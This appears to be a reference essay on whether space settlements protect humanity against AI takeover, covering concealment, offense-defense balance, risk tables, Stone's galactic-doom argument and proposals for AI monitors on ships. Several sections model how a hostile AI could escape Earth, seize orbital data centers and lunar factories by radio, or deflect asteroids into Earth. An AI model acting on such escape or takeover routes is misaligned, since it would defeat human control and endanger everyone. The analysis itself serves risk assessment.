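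Colonists could try to hide their destination by changing course after they were last seen. A secret change of 1 km per second would put a ship about 300 million km from its predicted position after 10 years, twice the distance between Earth and the Sun. But the engine burn would be hot and bright, and every later supply flight would risk revealing the destination. A young colony needs years of supplies, so the colonies that are easiest to hide are the least likely to be self-sufficient. An established colony might do better by secretly founding a second one that appeared in no records on Earth.

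Heat is less likely to reveal a colony around another star. By the formula above, a settlement at Proxima Centauri would need to give off about 150 times as much heat as all of humanity does today for the Webb telescope to see it from here. Being hard to see from here would not help much against an AI that sent a probe to every nearby star, which it could easily do. Colonists might be harder to find if they lived on a comet drifting between the stars.

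### How little damage would kill a colony

One reader who replied to Rendall's post argued that an AI able to wipe out humanity on Earth could do the same throughout the solar system, because the other planets are far less habitable and settlements there would be easier to destroy. Settlers on Mars would depend on their buildings for breathable air, whereas people on Earth whose homes are wrecked can still breathe, find water and walk to the next town.

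Suppose a dome on Mars holds a million cubic meters of air at Earth's normal pressure. A hole of 1 square meter would let half of it out in about an hour, and a hole of 10 square meters in about six minutes. Bulkheads, spare domes and deep tunnels would help, but every shelter would still depend on power and oxygen.

The attacker would not need advanced weapons. A one-ton lump of metal hitting Mars at 6 km per second, roughly the speed at which spacecraft arrive there now, would release as much energy as four tons of TNT. Many such lumps, aimed at the reactors and greenhouses, could kill people who survived the first impacts.

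### Warning and defense

The political scientist Daniel Deudney compared a settled solar system to "the Polynesian diaspora—with hydrogen bombs". Rendall replied that bombs do not matter if nobody can deliver them to the next island, and matter less if delivery is slow enough for the islanders to prepare. An attacker has to project power across a huge distance, so a settlement that can see the attack coming should have the advantage. Rendall makes an exception for settlements that have lost modern technology.

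Colonists could have years of warning. If those at Proxima saw the AI launch a probe at 0.5c, they would have more than four years before it arrived, and at 0.1c they would have 38. New Horizons reached Pluto in less than 10 years, which the reader who replied to Rendall considered too short to protect anyone. Ten years is enough time to evacuate a dome, but probably not to build a defense industry from scratch. Lasers would give no warning, and Deudney thought giant ones might be able to strike across the inner solar system. He expected distance to rule out instant strikes in the outer solar system and beyond, but Rendall suggests that this might not help much if the energy eventually reached its target.

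The researcher Beren Millidge makes the most detailed case for the defender, in an analysis of wars between galaxies. In an extract in Marginal Revolution's *Is space warfare offense-dominant or defense-dominant?* (2026), Millidge argues that invaders are at a disadvantage because they must carry the fuel they need to stop. 80,000 Hours, a careers nonprofit that made a video about the analysis, adds that the exhaust from braking would show the defenders exactly where the invaders were.

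Projectiles that do not stop are harder to see, but a defender only has to push them off course. If colonists spotted one a day before impact, a sideways push of 12 centimeters per second would make it miss by 10 km. A projectile with its own engine could steer back, and the outcome would then depend on which side could push harder for longer.

Millidge's defenders could win that contest because they have the energy of an entire galaxy and live in billions of moving habitats with no fixed location. 80,000 Hours says humanity is in the opposite position as long as it lives on a few predictable objects, such as Mars or a Dyson swarm around the Sun. Small colonies could copy part of the defenders' strategy by splitting up. If 10,000 people lived in 100 separate habitats, Webb could detect each habitat from only a tenth as far away as one colony of 10,000, and no single strike would kill everyone.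 But a hundred people cannot make everything they need, so the habitats would have to trade, and the AI could find them by following the ships.

### Destroying resources to deter an attack

The winners of Sandberg's races protect themselves by threatening to burn their resources rather than surrender them. That threat would not stop an AI that came to remove a possible rival, and it might not stop one that wanted the resources. Sandberg assumes civilizations at "technological maturity", which can turn matter into energy at will. Colonists without that ability could blow up their reactor, but the asteroid's metal would still be there.

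Even for a mature civilization, the threat works only if the invader would lose more than it could gain, and an AI with a Dyson swarm would have very little to lose. Launching a 15-ton probe at 0.8c takes 14 millionths of a second of the swarm's output. If the AI needed a million probes to overcome the defenses around another star like the Sun, launching them would take 14 seconds of output, which it would recover within 14 seconds of surrounding the new star. To make the attack a loss, the defenders would have to destroy the star or guard its remains so well that the AI could never use them.

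### Whether attack wins in the end

Stone (2025), in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*, takes the opposite view from Millidge. Nuclear weapons could destroy within an hour countries that took thousands of years to build, and Stone expects destruction to remain much easier than building at the limits of technology. Stone's main example is vacuum collapse, which nobody could stop. Another is a self-replicating probe that studies its target's defenses and redesigns itself to beat them. Stone admits to being in the minority among the people consulted, and puts the chance that such probes could end a galaxy-wide civilization at 75%.

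Vacuum collapse is a poor guide to what a misaligned AI would do, because it would also destroy the AI and everything it wanted. Stone mentions it mainly as a weapon for an AI that does not care about its own survival. The adaptive probe is more relevant, but the defenders could also redesign their defenses and would have more material on hand.

One reader replying to Stone's post thinks that a civilization with even one Dyson swarm is "virtually invulnerable", unless people are very wrong about physics. Stone suggests in footnotes that star systems may be easier to defend than to attack until a civilization uses the full power of its star, as a Dyson swarm would allow, after which attackers have the advantage. The two disagree about whether a Dyson swarm favors the defender, and nobody has evidence that could settle the matter.

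This disagreement hardly matters for the colonists, because both sides are discussing civilizations with far more power than a settlement would have. In the rough model given earlier, fifteen years after starting on Mercury, the AI would have about 9 billion times as much power as a colony of 10,000 people. By an old military rule of thumb, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength. Even if distance raised that to a million times, the AI would have thousands of times the strength it needed.

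The colonists' chances would be better in the first months after a takeover, when the AI might have only Earth's existing rockets and other uses for them. A large, well-armed colony might shoot down a few ships. That would give it some years, but the AI would be growing much faster than the colony could.

To keep up with the AI, the colony would need industry that grew as quickly, which would probably require a superintelligence of its own. The reader who replied to Stone expects superintelligence to arrive before people can settle other stars, because it is easier to develop. A colony that built one to defend itself would face the same risk of misalignment that Earth had failed to avoid.

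## When every settlement builds its own AI

In most of the scenarios so far, the dangerous AI comes from Earth, but a colony might also build advanced AI to defend itself, to make up for having so few workers, or because its companies compete as companies on Earth do. Each settlement that does so is another place where AI could go wrong, and an AI that took over Mars could reach Earth as easily as one from Earth could reach Mars. With enough such settlements, spreading out could make extinction more likely.

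### Weakest links

When several parties share a danger, the outcome sometimes depends on whichever of them does worst. The economist Jack Hirshleifer described this in 1983 with an island whose people each look after the sea wall on their own land. The flood comes in at the lowest stretch, however high the rest of the wall is. *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), a game theory paper, likewise defines weakest-link games as those in which the smallest contribution sets the result for everyone. In a best-shot problem, by contrast, one success is enough. If a hundred laboratories look for a vaccine, only one has to find it.

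Surviving an asteroid is a best-shot problem, because humanity continues if people on any one planet survive. A misaligned AI that can cross space could make survival a weakest-link problem, because one careless settlement could doom the others.

Weakest-link problems also give people less reason to be careful. In the game theory paper, each player's best reply is to match the smallest contribution, just as nobody on the island gains by building higher than the lowest wall. A colony that expected another world to be reckless would therefore have less reason to spend heavily on making its own AI safe, though it would still have some, because its own people would be the first victims if its AI took over. The paper suggests that players could overcome their distrust by committing in advance to match one another. Settlements could do this only if they knew what the others were doing, and news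 would take at least ten years to travel between settlements ten light-years apart.

### How the risk grows with the number of settlements

The simple model at the start of this reference had one colony, which built no dangerous AI. Now suppose there are n settlements, counting Earth, and each builds advanced AI once. Each has the same takeover chance, q, and each takeover has the same spread chance, s. A given settlement then has a chance of q × s of producing an AI that ends them all. The chance that at least one of them does so is:

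1 − (1 − qs)ⁿ

If q and s are both 10%, qs is 1%. The chance of losing everyone is then about 10% with 10 settlements and 63% with 100.

Everyone could also die without any AI spreading, if every settlement fell to its own AI. The chance of that is (q(1 − s))ⁿ. When q is 10%, this is at most 1% for two settlements and quickly becomes negligible as more are added. The next table, an illustration made for this reference, includes this chance and keeps q at 10%, so a single world would have a 10% chance of losing everyone.

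| Spread chance (s) | 2 settlements | 10 settlements | 100 settlements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2% | 1% | 9.5% |
| 10% | 2.8% | 9.6% | 63% |
| 50% | 10% | 40% | 99% |
| 95% | 18% | 63% | Nearly 100% |

When the risk is small, the formula gives roughly n × q × s. The risk for a single world is q, so n settlements are safer only if s is below about 1/n. That limit is about 10% for ten settlements and about 1% for a hundred. For two settlements, it is exactly 50%, whatever q is. With more than two, a higher q raises the limit slightly. If q were 50%, ten settlements would still be safer than one world with s at 13%.

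Building its own AI can cancel the protection a colony offers. If s is 50%, the colony's AI raises the chance of total loss from 5% back to 10%, the same as for a single world. If s is 95%, it raises the chance from 9.5% to 18%. Garrett's proposal to test advanced AI on remote outposts would deliberately create colonies with their own AI.

A few settlements can be safer than one or many. When s is 1%, three settlements give the lowest risk, about 0.4%. Ord similarly argues that expansion into space in general makes humanity safer up to a certain size and less safe beyond that.

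### Surviving more than one takeover

The table holds s fixed, but an AI would be more likely to miss a settlement if it had to destroy a hundred than if it had to destroy two. Some settlements might have cut themselves off, as *Space settlement and the time of perils* predicts. But a hundred settlements would also produce more takeovers, and survivors would have to escape all of them.

The next table, also made for this reference, allows for both effects. It shows the chance of losing everyone if each takeover has a fixed chance of destroying each of the other settlements. It keeps q at 10% and assumes that all the settlements build AI at about the same time, so an early takeover doesn't prevent later ones.

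| Settlements | A takeover destroys each of the others with 20% chance | A takeover destroys each of the others with 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 4.6% | 15% |
| 5 | 0.6% | 21% |
| 20 | 0.04% | 44% |
| 100 | 1% | 99% |

A hundred settlements would suffer about ten takeovers. If each takeover has an 80% chance of destroying a given settlement, that settlement has about a one in ten million chance of surviving all ten. If each takeover has only a 20% chance of destroying it, its chance of survival is 11%, so some settlements would almost certainly survive. Even then, the risk of losing every settlement eventually rises again as their number grows.

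An AI with part of a Dyson swarm could send a probe to every star system within 100 light-years, so the right-hand column seems more realistic for nearby colonies. The left-hand column could apply if takeovers usually produced AIs with no interest in other worlds.

Both tables assume that the settlements' chances are independent, which may be badly wrong. Suppose there is a 2% chance that making AI safe is so hard that each settlement has a 50% chance of building one that kills everyone, and a 98% chance that it is easy enough that none of them does. Each settlement's qs is still 1%. But with a hundred settlements, the chance that everyone dies is 2% instead of 63%, because either all the settlements are safe or all of them face the same high risk.

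### Stone's argument

Stone, a researcher at Imperial College London, applied similar reasoning to a whole galaxy in *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future*. Anything with a fixed chance of happening each century becomes nearly certain over enough centuries, and it is likely to happen sooner if more independent groups could cause it. A settled galaxy would have many such groups. Suppose each of 100 billion star systems had a one-in-a-trillion chance per century of starting a disaster that destroyed them all. The chance of such a disaster would be about 10% per century and about 50% over seven centuries.

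Stone listed ten dangers that might destroy a civilization of any size, and guessed for each the chance that it was possible and the chance that it would succeed if somebody set it off. Stone gave superintelligence 100% and 80%, and vacuum collapse 50% and 100%. *The Probability of Vacuum Metastability and Artificial Vacuum Decay* (Stone, Saleh and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of experts on vacuum collapse, and Stone's 50% reflects their views on whether it is possible in principle. The experts thought it much less likely that anyone could trigger one. Stone also assumes that the list contains fewer than half of the dangers that exist.

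Stone thinks that solving AI alignment, the problem of making AI pursue the goals its makers intend, would not be enough, even if one world solved it completely. A civilization elsewhere could still build a hostile superintelligence, perhaps deliberately, and Stone expects destruction to be easier than defense. Stone thinks the most likely reason for anyone to destroy a galactic civilization is to end suffering on a vast scale.

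Others had already questioned whether expansion would make people safer. *Why we should think twice about colonizing space*, a 2018 Nautilus article by the philosopher Émile Torres, asked whether the trillions of lives that enthusiasts hope for would be worth living. Torres also argued that distance would rule out a common government. Stone answers that a government would have to travel with the settlers or ahead of them. Stone wants one that nobody could overthrow or avoid, and that could recognize every route to these disasters, detect anyone attempting one, and stop them. Stone concedes that this is close to a description of God and may require a superintelligence. Stone would ban interstellar travel until such a system exists.

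The argument is weaker than its language suggests. Stone calls a disaster "effectively 100%" likely and gives superintelligence an 80% chance of then killing everyone, which implies at least an 80% chance of extinction. Yet Stone commented under the post that "probably" in the title meant a chance of just over 50%. The difference may reflect the chance that governance works, since the higher figures assume there is none.

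Another reader thought Stone was treating disasters as too independent, and compared the problem to a coin that might have heads on both sides. If a settled galaxy survives for a very long time, that is evidence that the coin can never land tails. Stone agreed, but replied that nobody could tell such a coin from one that lands heads 99.9999999% of the time. That is true, but the difference would matter only over a huge number of flips. If a hundred settlements each flipped the second coin once, the chance of any tails would be about one in ten million.

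### The vulnerable universe

Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, suggested that at some level of technology, civilization would almost certainly be devastated by default, for example if anyone with basic training in biology could kill millions. Bostrom thought preventing this would take much stronger policing and global governance. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog named Stone's argument the "vulnerable universe hypothesis" after Bostrom's, and Stone adopted the name in a follow-up.

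The follow-up is more cautious. Stone now puts the chance that these dangers are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20% to 70%, "depending on the day". Stone now expects physics to favor defenders, which removes one of the main reasons for the 80% figure. Stone's four biggest worries no longer include superintelligence separately, only as something that self-replicating spacecraft might carry. Stone thinks these spacecraft might be easy to stop unless they first grew powerful in empty space. Stone also says that AI alignment is the most useful thing to work on now.

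According to the follow-up, a disaster becomes inevitable when a galaxy's inhabitants are powerful, numerous and free to act independently, so removing any one of these conditions would help. Stone considers ways to remove each, mostly for physics disasters, and some of them are poorly suited to AI.

An enforcer could cap how much energy and matter each civilization controls. That might stop people from causing a vacuum collapse, if causing one takes the output of many stars. But people on Earth are trying to build a superintelligence with a small part of one planet's electricity, so a cap low enough to stop settlers from building one would leave them with very little.

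People could keep the number of independent groups small by staying at home and sending out only machines to gather resources. No one would then be out there to build a dangerous AI, but humanity would lose whatever protection comes from living in more than one place.

Stone considers the third condition the easiest to remove. If settlers everywhere shared the same values, or took the same AI with them, they would be unlikely to do anything reckless. Advanced civilizations might also converge on similar values without being made to, and Stone regards this as one of the best reasons not to be alarmed.

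### Whether the risk would keep adding up

A commenter, Lukas, thought interstellar travel would probably not doom anyone, mainly because people would see the problem coming. Lukas argued that settling other stars is slow and difficult, so very capable AIs would probably exist first and, if people had solved alignment, have plenty of time to find solutions. Lukas also doubted that self-replicating machines, one of the threats on Stone's list, could end a galactic civilization, because an advanced civilization could watch for hostile machines and destroy them early. For superintelligence, Lukas put the chance that attackers have the advantage below 50%, which implies much less danger than Stone's 80%.

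Lukas's point about watching for hostile machines also applies to the tables above, which leave out the settlements that succeed. If a hundred settlements build superintelligence and q is 10%, about 90 would have powerful AIs on their side. Those 90 might be able to contain the other ten, which would again make survival closer to a best-shot problem. This works only if the successful settlements notice the hostile AIs in time, which depends on which AIs arrive first and how far apart the settlements are.

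The total risk would also stay limited if each settlement learned from the last. Suppose the first has a 1% chance of ending everyone, and each later one has a risk 10% lower than the one before. The total risk would never exceed 10%, however many settlements were built. If the risk halved each time, the total would never exceed 2%. Knowledge of how to make AI safe is easy to copy, so a falling risk is plausible. Stone's near-certainty depends on each settlement's risk staying above some fixed level.

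Knowing how to align an AI prevents accidents but doesn't stop someone who wants to cause a disaster. If each settlement independently had a 1 in 10,000 chance of deliberately building an AI that killed everyone, 10,000 settlements would together have a 63% chance of doing so. A comment on *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* describes the worst case as one in which extinction follows if anyone wants it and the danger rises quickly with population.

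The other reason is cost. The same comment suggests that people would reduce extinction risk only until further reductions cost more than they were worth. A settlement that counted only its own safety would stop too soon.

### Whether settlers could outrun a disaster

Settlers could not rely on speed to escape a disaster that spreads at the speed of light. One reader of *Interstellar travel will probably doom the long-term future* suggested that probes flying in opposite directions near the speed of light would separate at almost twice that speed, so no disaster could reach them all. Another reader pointed out that speeds don't add up that way. Two probes that leave home in opposite directions at 0.7c move at 0.94c relative to each other, so light from one still reaches the other. The expansion of the universe would eventually put them out of each other's reach, but only after about 20 billion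 years. Until then, such a disaster would leave survivors only in a thin shell at the edge of settled space.

*Destroying the universe*, a 2026 essay on vacuum collapse, models how thin the shell of survivors would be. Settlers expand at the speed of light, and those in some galaxies set off a collapse that spreads equally fast. A collapse that starts behind the frontier never catches it, so most of the survivors are there. Calculating from the essay's assumptions, about 64% of the galaxies survive if ten collapses start within the region that settlers can reach, about 12% if 100 do, and about 1% if 1,000 do.

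If the disaster travels faster than the settlers, it can reach even the frontier, and the share of survivors shrinks exponentially as the number of disasters grows. A delay before the disaster starts would help, but even if a collapse began a million years after people arrived in a galaxy, settlers would have to fly within about 20 km per second of light speed to stay ahead.

An AI's probes could not reach light speed, so they would be easier to outrun than a collapse. People at the frontier would be safe as long as they kept moving and their spacecraft were at least as fast as the probes. This would prevent extinction, but nearly everyone living behind the frontier would die.

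### An AI aboard every ship

Buck, another commenter on Stone's post, thought people would probably find a way to enforce laws across space, for example by sending AI monitors with the settlers to stop them from doing anything dangerous. If Earth built a superintelligence that stayed safe, and copies of it went with every ship and kept anyone from building a rival, humanity would face one AI transition instead of n. A reader on the forum LessWrong argued that something like this would happen anyway, because superintelligence would almost certainly come before an interstellar civilization and would control the settlements. Stone replied that the first ship might leave before superintelligence arrived.

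A less intrusive system might only raise the alarm. The commenter Jacob Watts proposed monitors that would have little power of their own and would instantly delete everything irrelevant to superweapons. Stone doubted that help would arrive in time. For AI, by the earlier estimate, a response at 0.8c would come too late to stop a rival superintelligence more than about 14 light-years away. Beyond that distance, the monitor would itself need the power to stop people.

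A monitor with that much power would create two new risks. It might have a hidden flaw, and because every ship would carry the same flaw, the settlements would fail together. It might also work as designed and become a permanent ruler. Stone admits that the proposal has "very authoritarian vibes", and Ord's list of existential risks includes tyranny and the permanent adoption of bad values. People under such a system would survive, but they might lose the ability to change how they live.

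An example made for this report shows when that trade might be worth making. Suppose Earth has kept its own AI safe and plans 99 new settlements, each with an independent 1% chance of building an AI that ends everyone. Without monitors, the chance that at least one settlement builds such an AI is 63%. Someone who considers permanent tyranny as bad as extinction should prefer monitors if the chance of the monitors becoming tyrants is below 63%. With nine new settlements, that chance would have to be below about 9%. The case for monitors is therefore strong for a galaxy of settlements and weak for a few colonies, unless each colony is very dangerous.

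Some defenders of the idea hope the control could be narrow. One of Stone's readers imagined enforcers with great strength but almost no authority. They would prevent catastrophes and tyranny and otherwise leave people alone. Settlers could amend the rules as their cultures changed. But even a narrow rule against dangerous AI would need wide surveillance. A program that becomes a superintelligence may look much like any other program, so the monitor would have to inspect every large computer. Another reader worried that making every star system safe in the same way would leave less room for different ways of living.

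The rules would need to allow amendments because the people who wrote them would have made mistakes. Stone suggests that a central authority send updates at the speed of light, but acknowledges that this authority would be a single point of failure. An AI that took over the central world could send an update that turned every monitor against the settlers it was guarding. The monitors could instead require several worlds to approve each change, but if those worlds were 20 light-years apart, even an urgent correction would take decades.

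## What colonies founded before transformative AI would change

Colonists would be in a better position if they had settled before anyone built transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. Their colony could already be growing its own food, and its software would be older than any AI capable of a takeover. On present trends, people are very unlikely to settle space that early.

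### The present position

AI development is far ahead of space settlement. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, tested public AI models for the nonprofit evaluator METR and found that the length of the tasks they can complete doubles about every 3.6 months. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models can finish tasks that take a human expert about a working week, though they still fall short of people on work that needs judgment. In space, NASA's Artemis II mission in 2026 was the first crewed flight to the Moon since 1972. NASA is working with companies on lunar landers (Beckinger, 2026, *NASA, Partners Accelerate Lander Development for 2028 Moon Missions*), and its target for a moon base is 2032 (Dinner, 2026, *NASA unveils $10 billion in moon base contracts*). SpaceX's Starship,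 the rocket meant for Mars, has reached orbit. But SpaceX's plan for Mars depends on refueling one Starship from another, which it had still not tried after its July test flight, according to Space Daily's *The biggest unproven technology standing between Starship and Mars* (2026).

METR's trend may exaggerate what AI can do in real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) calculates that task lengths extrapolated from the trend are 33 times those that OpenAI's models handle reliably inside the company, and 41 times those at Google. If the trend is right about the speed of progress, a factor of 33 puts AI's ability in real work about 18 months behind it. Naam also finds that the gap is growing, which would make the delay longer. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalyzes METR's data and finds that the doubling time changes by less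 than 10% in every variation of the analysis, though the task lengths could be off by a factor of 2.3.

The forecasters at the AI Futures Project expect AI to improve even faster as it takes over more of its own development. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, predict that in 2027 AI companies will be able to do better with only AI researchers than with the best human ones. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will arrive before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI development, though the forecasters think there is an urgent need to do so.

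Nobody expects a self-sufficient colony that soon. According to Fox 35 Orlando's *Life on the moon?*, the first two phases of NASA's Moon base would land about 64 tons of cargo by 2032. The International Space Station weighs more than six times as much and still needs regular deliveries. TMTPost (2026), a Chinese technology news site, reported in July that Musk hoped to build a self-sufficient city on the Moon within 10 years and send thousands of people to Mars within 10 to 12. But SpaceX warned in a filing for investors that settlements on the Moon and Mars rely on unproven technologies and may never be commercially viable, Wang (2026) reported for Reuters.

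Even on Musk's schedule, Mars would probably depend on Earth for most of this century. He has said that a self-sustaining city there would need about a million people. Suppose, for illustration, that 5,000 people live on Mars in 2037 and the population then grows by 10% a year. It would reach a million in about 2093.

A colony could be ready before transformative AI only if AI progress slowed down for decades or a much smaller colony could survive alone. A long slowdown would also give researchers more time to make AI safe, which would lower both q, the chance of a takeover, and the value of the hedge, q(1 − s).

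### Which disasters a colony could survive

The next table assumes that the colonists arrived before transformative AI, can live without supplies from Earth, and have not built a dangerous AI of their own. The judgments in it are original to this report.

| Disaster on Earth | Mars | Outer solar system | Another star |
|---|---|---|---|
| A superintelligence that keeps expanding | Does not help. Existing rockets can get there in months, and everyone knows where the towns are. | Helps rarely. A buried colony might escape notice if Earth had no record of it. | Delays the end. Fast probes would still catch up with slow settlers. |
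| An AI that takes Earth and stops there | Probably helps, unless the AI sees the colonists as a threat. | Helps, and an AI guarding its surroundings is less likely to reach this far. | Helps, though the extra distance adds little. |
| An AI-driven war that also ruins the AI's infrastructure | Helps, unless the war includes Mars. | Helps. Few weapons could reach it. | Helps. No existing weapon could reach it. |
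| An engineered disease that leaves nobody to run the AI's machines | Helps, if no infected ship lands. | Helps. The voyage takes years, so most diseases would show themselves on the way. | Helps. A ship would take decades or more. |
| A slow loss of human control | Doubtful. The colony would probably use the same AI as Earth. | Possibly helps. Trade would be slow, but the few people there would need a lot of automation. | Helps only if the colony can manage with little AI. |

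The table leaves out the Moon, the target of most current plans. It is about three days' flight from Earth, so infected passengers could land before they had symptoms, and an AI guarding Earth would almost certainly guard the Moon too. A self-sufficient lunar city would therefore be useful mainly after a war.

### If the AI keeps expanding

Founding colonies early would mostly delay their destruction by an expanding superintelligence. Suppose a colony of 10,000 people around another star survives for 200 years before the superintelligence's probes arrive. With lifespans of 80 years, about 25,000 people would live there in that time, which would matter a great deal to them but would not save humanity.

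The delay could matter more if, in the meantime, rival AIs on Earth destroyed one another or the AI changed its goals and called off its probes. Nobody can say how likely either event is, and colonists could do little to bring one about.

### If the AI stops at Earth

An AI that wanted only Earth could leave the colonists alone indefinitely. But it might also want to control some of the space around Earth, to stop asteroids and watch for attackers, so colonies farther away than Mars would have a better chance of being left alone.

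The colonists would never know for certain that the AI had stopped. A century without an attack could mean that the AI had no interest in them, or that it was occupied on Earth. The colonists would also have to avoid looking dangerous, which might mean never building advanced AI or large launchers.

If the AI ran everything on Earth but let people there live, the colony would not be needed to prevent extinction, though its people would still govern themselves.

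### If the disaster ruins the AI too

Garrett's scenario of a nuclear war started by AI weapons is one of the easiest for a colony to survive. Today's nuclear missiles can cross an ocean in half an hour but cannot reach Mars. The warheads would have to be launched on interplanetary rockets, which would take more than six months to arrive, and efficient routes open only about every 26 months. A war fought at the speed of AI weapons would be over long before the warheads arrived. The exception is a war between powers that both already have settlements and weapons on Mars.

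Disease is a little more dangerous, because people carry it. The flight to Mars would reveal most infections before landing. An engineered virus that caused no symptoms for a year could land unnoticed, but only if a ship left within about five months of its release. Since ships would leave in clusters every 26 months, the colony would often avoid infection by luck. It could improve its chances by quarantining new arrivals for a year or two.

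These disasters would destroy the AI only if it still needed people to run its power stations and chip factories. A colony therefore protects best against fairly weak AI, in the years before machines can maintain themselves. If Lifland and colleagues are right about the pace of AI progress, those years may be few and will end before any colony is self-sufficient.

### Whether colonies could help during a slow loss of control

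People could also lose control without a war or takeover. If AI did nearly all the work, companies and governments would depend less on people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and would have less reason to serve them. Companies that profited from replacing people could spend some of the profit on changing laws and public opinion, making it easier to replace more people. Researchers call this gradual disempowerment.

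Some people think colonies would be more useful against a gradual loss of human control than against a sudden takeover. In the early stages, AI would make building settlements faster while humans still decided what to build. People would lose the power to direct resources to settlements only later, so more might get built by then than in a world without AI. Garrett likewise expects AI to be a key tool in the breakthroughs that make settlement possible.

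Whether this works depends on how long people stay in charge. Take the 65 years estimated above as the time a self-sufficient colony would need at a steady pace, and suppose AI makes construction faster and faster. This illustration, made for this reference, gives the years people would need to keep control:

| How quickly construction speeds up | Years of control needed |
|---|---|
| Pace doubles every 10 years | 25 |
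| Pace doubles every 5 years | 17 |
| Pace doubles every 2 years | 9 |

These figures assume that people direct all the resources until the last day and none afterward. If their share shrank steadily to zero instead, the middle row would rise from 17 years to 26. The bottom row may also be too optimistic because only four or five efficient launch periods to Mars fit into nine years, so robots would have to do most of the construction from local materials.

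The main objection is that a colony built by AI may also depend on it. Jim Cantrell, a member of SpaceX's founding team, told the New York Post that "the robots build the settlement before the humans show up". Zimmerman (2026), in *Elon Musk’s plans to colonize space launches this year*, also quotes him as expecting satellites to provide the computing power, so that each robot would not need a capable AI of its own. Settlers would arrive in a town built and repaired by robots that relied on a computer network the settlers did not own. If humans lost control of the economy on Earth, the settlers could lose control of theirs too.

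Supporters reply that a small society can more easily resist handing control to AI. A few thousand people can agree on rules that billions cannot, and founders who share a culture could choose to keep people in charge. This argument has some merit. For decades, spacecraft crews have relied on life-support systems run by simple software, so keeping the air breathable on Mars does not require advanced AI.

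A small colony founded before transformative AI might still depend on machines to make much of what it needs. With so few workers, it would have a stronger reason than any country on Earth to automate jobs. The founders could limit this by bringing more people, but then the colony would take longer to build, and the argument for it depends on building it quickly.

If an AI economy ended up running Earth and kept growing, it would endanger even a colony that had kept control of its own affairs, just as any other expanding AI would. Humans' slow loss of control on Earth would have given the colony a chance to get started, but no lasting protection.

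### Where the remaining value lies

Most of a colony's remaining value comes from protecting against two kinds of disaster: those that kill everyone on Earth and destroy the AI too, and takeovers by an AI whose goals don't extend beyond Earth. In the first kind, no AI ends up in charge, so the colony would preserve humanity as it would after an asteroid impact. AI makes this protection more valuable because it makes devastating wars and engineered diseases more likely.

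Bunkers on Earth would often work as well as a colony against the first kind. A colony would do better only where a shelter would fail, for example if a deadly organism persisted in soil and water for longer than the stored food lasted.

Against an AI that takes over Earth but doesn't expand beyond it, a bunker is much less useful because it is on the planet the AI has taken. This is the disaster for which a colony has no good substitute, but its likelihood also depends most on guesses about an AI's motives. Someone who thinks nearly every misaligned superintelligence would keep expanding should give this scenario little weight.

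### Space industry as a defense

Another argument for going to space early is that a safe AI might need the resources there to defend people on Earth. *Space colonization and scientific discovery could be mandatory for successful defensive AI*, an online post presented as a quick draft, imagines several superintelligences, some friendly and some hostile. The friendly ones obey companies, armies or governments, which may have no interest in settling space or no authority to do it. A hostile AI escapes from Earth, builds an industry from the material it finds in space, and then attacks, perhaps with a laser beam wider than Earth or by steering an asteroid into it.

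The post draws a general rule from this. If controlling more resources can give one side a decisive advantage, the defenders must control enough of them to beat any weapon somebody could build from the rest. It applies the same rule to scientific discoveries that could become weapons. The rule is close to true by definition, so the question is how quickly an escaped AI could gain such an advantage.

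In the rough model of Mercury used earlier, an AI that starts with 1 square kilometer of collectors would have as much power as humanity uses today after about seven years, and more than all the sunlight that reaches Earth after about 14. From then on, even a defender that covered all of Earth in solar panels would have less power than the AI.

One reader objected that large structures in space are easy to wreck. A defender on Earth could collapse a large, thin laser mirror with a cheap projectile, so Earth would have the advantage until the other side's energy supply became overwhelming. The reply was that an AI could build farther away, out of reach. That is possible, but sunlight at Jupiter's distance is about 180 times weaker than at Mercury's. In the earlier model, reducing each collector's yield by a factor of 100 lengthened the work from 29 years to 94. An AI that relied on sunlight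 would therefore lose decades of growth by building that far out, although one with fusion power might not.

Colonies founded before transformative AI would make asteroids available as weapons sooner. In an illustrative calculation for this report, an attacker changes the speed of a rock 10 km wide by 1 meter per second, throwing off part of the rock at 10 km per second. This takes about as much energy as humanity now uses in four days. Ignoring the curve of its orbit, the rock would be about 300,000 km off its old path after ten years, so an asteroid that would have passed inside the Moon's orbit could hit Earth instead.

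Defenders who noticed an asteroid a year before it hit Earth could make it miss by changing its speed by about 20 centimeters per second. With a month's notice, they would need about 2.5 meters per second. Either would require telescopes already watching and heavy equipment already in space. This is a reasonable argument for putting machines in space early, but a town on Mars would add little to the defense.

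Building that industry early could also help a hostile AI escape Earth. In *Elon Musk reveals SpaceX plans to build satellite factories on the moon*, Kovac describes SpaceX's plans to manufacture off Earth. Without factories or computers in space, a hostile AI would have to get hardware past whoever controlled the launch sites, and defenders could watch those sites. With data centers in orbit and automated factories on the Moon, it could transmit itself by radio and take them over. Early industry would help the defenders only if they could keep it secure and the AI running it was safe to begin with.
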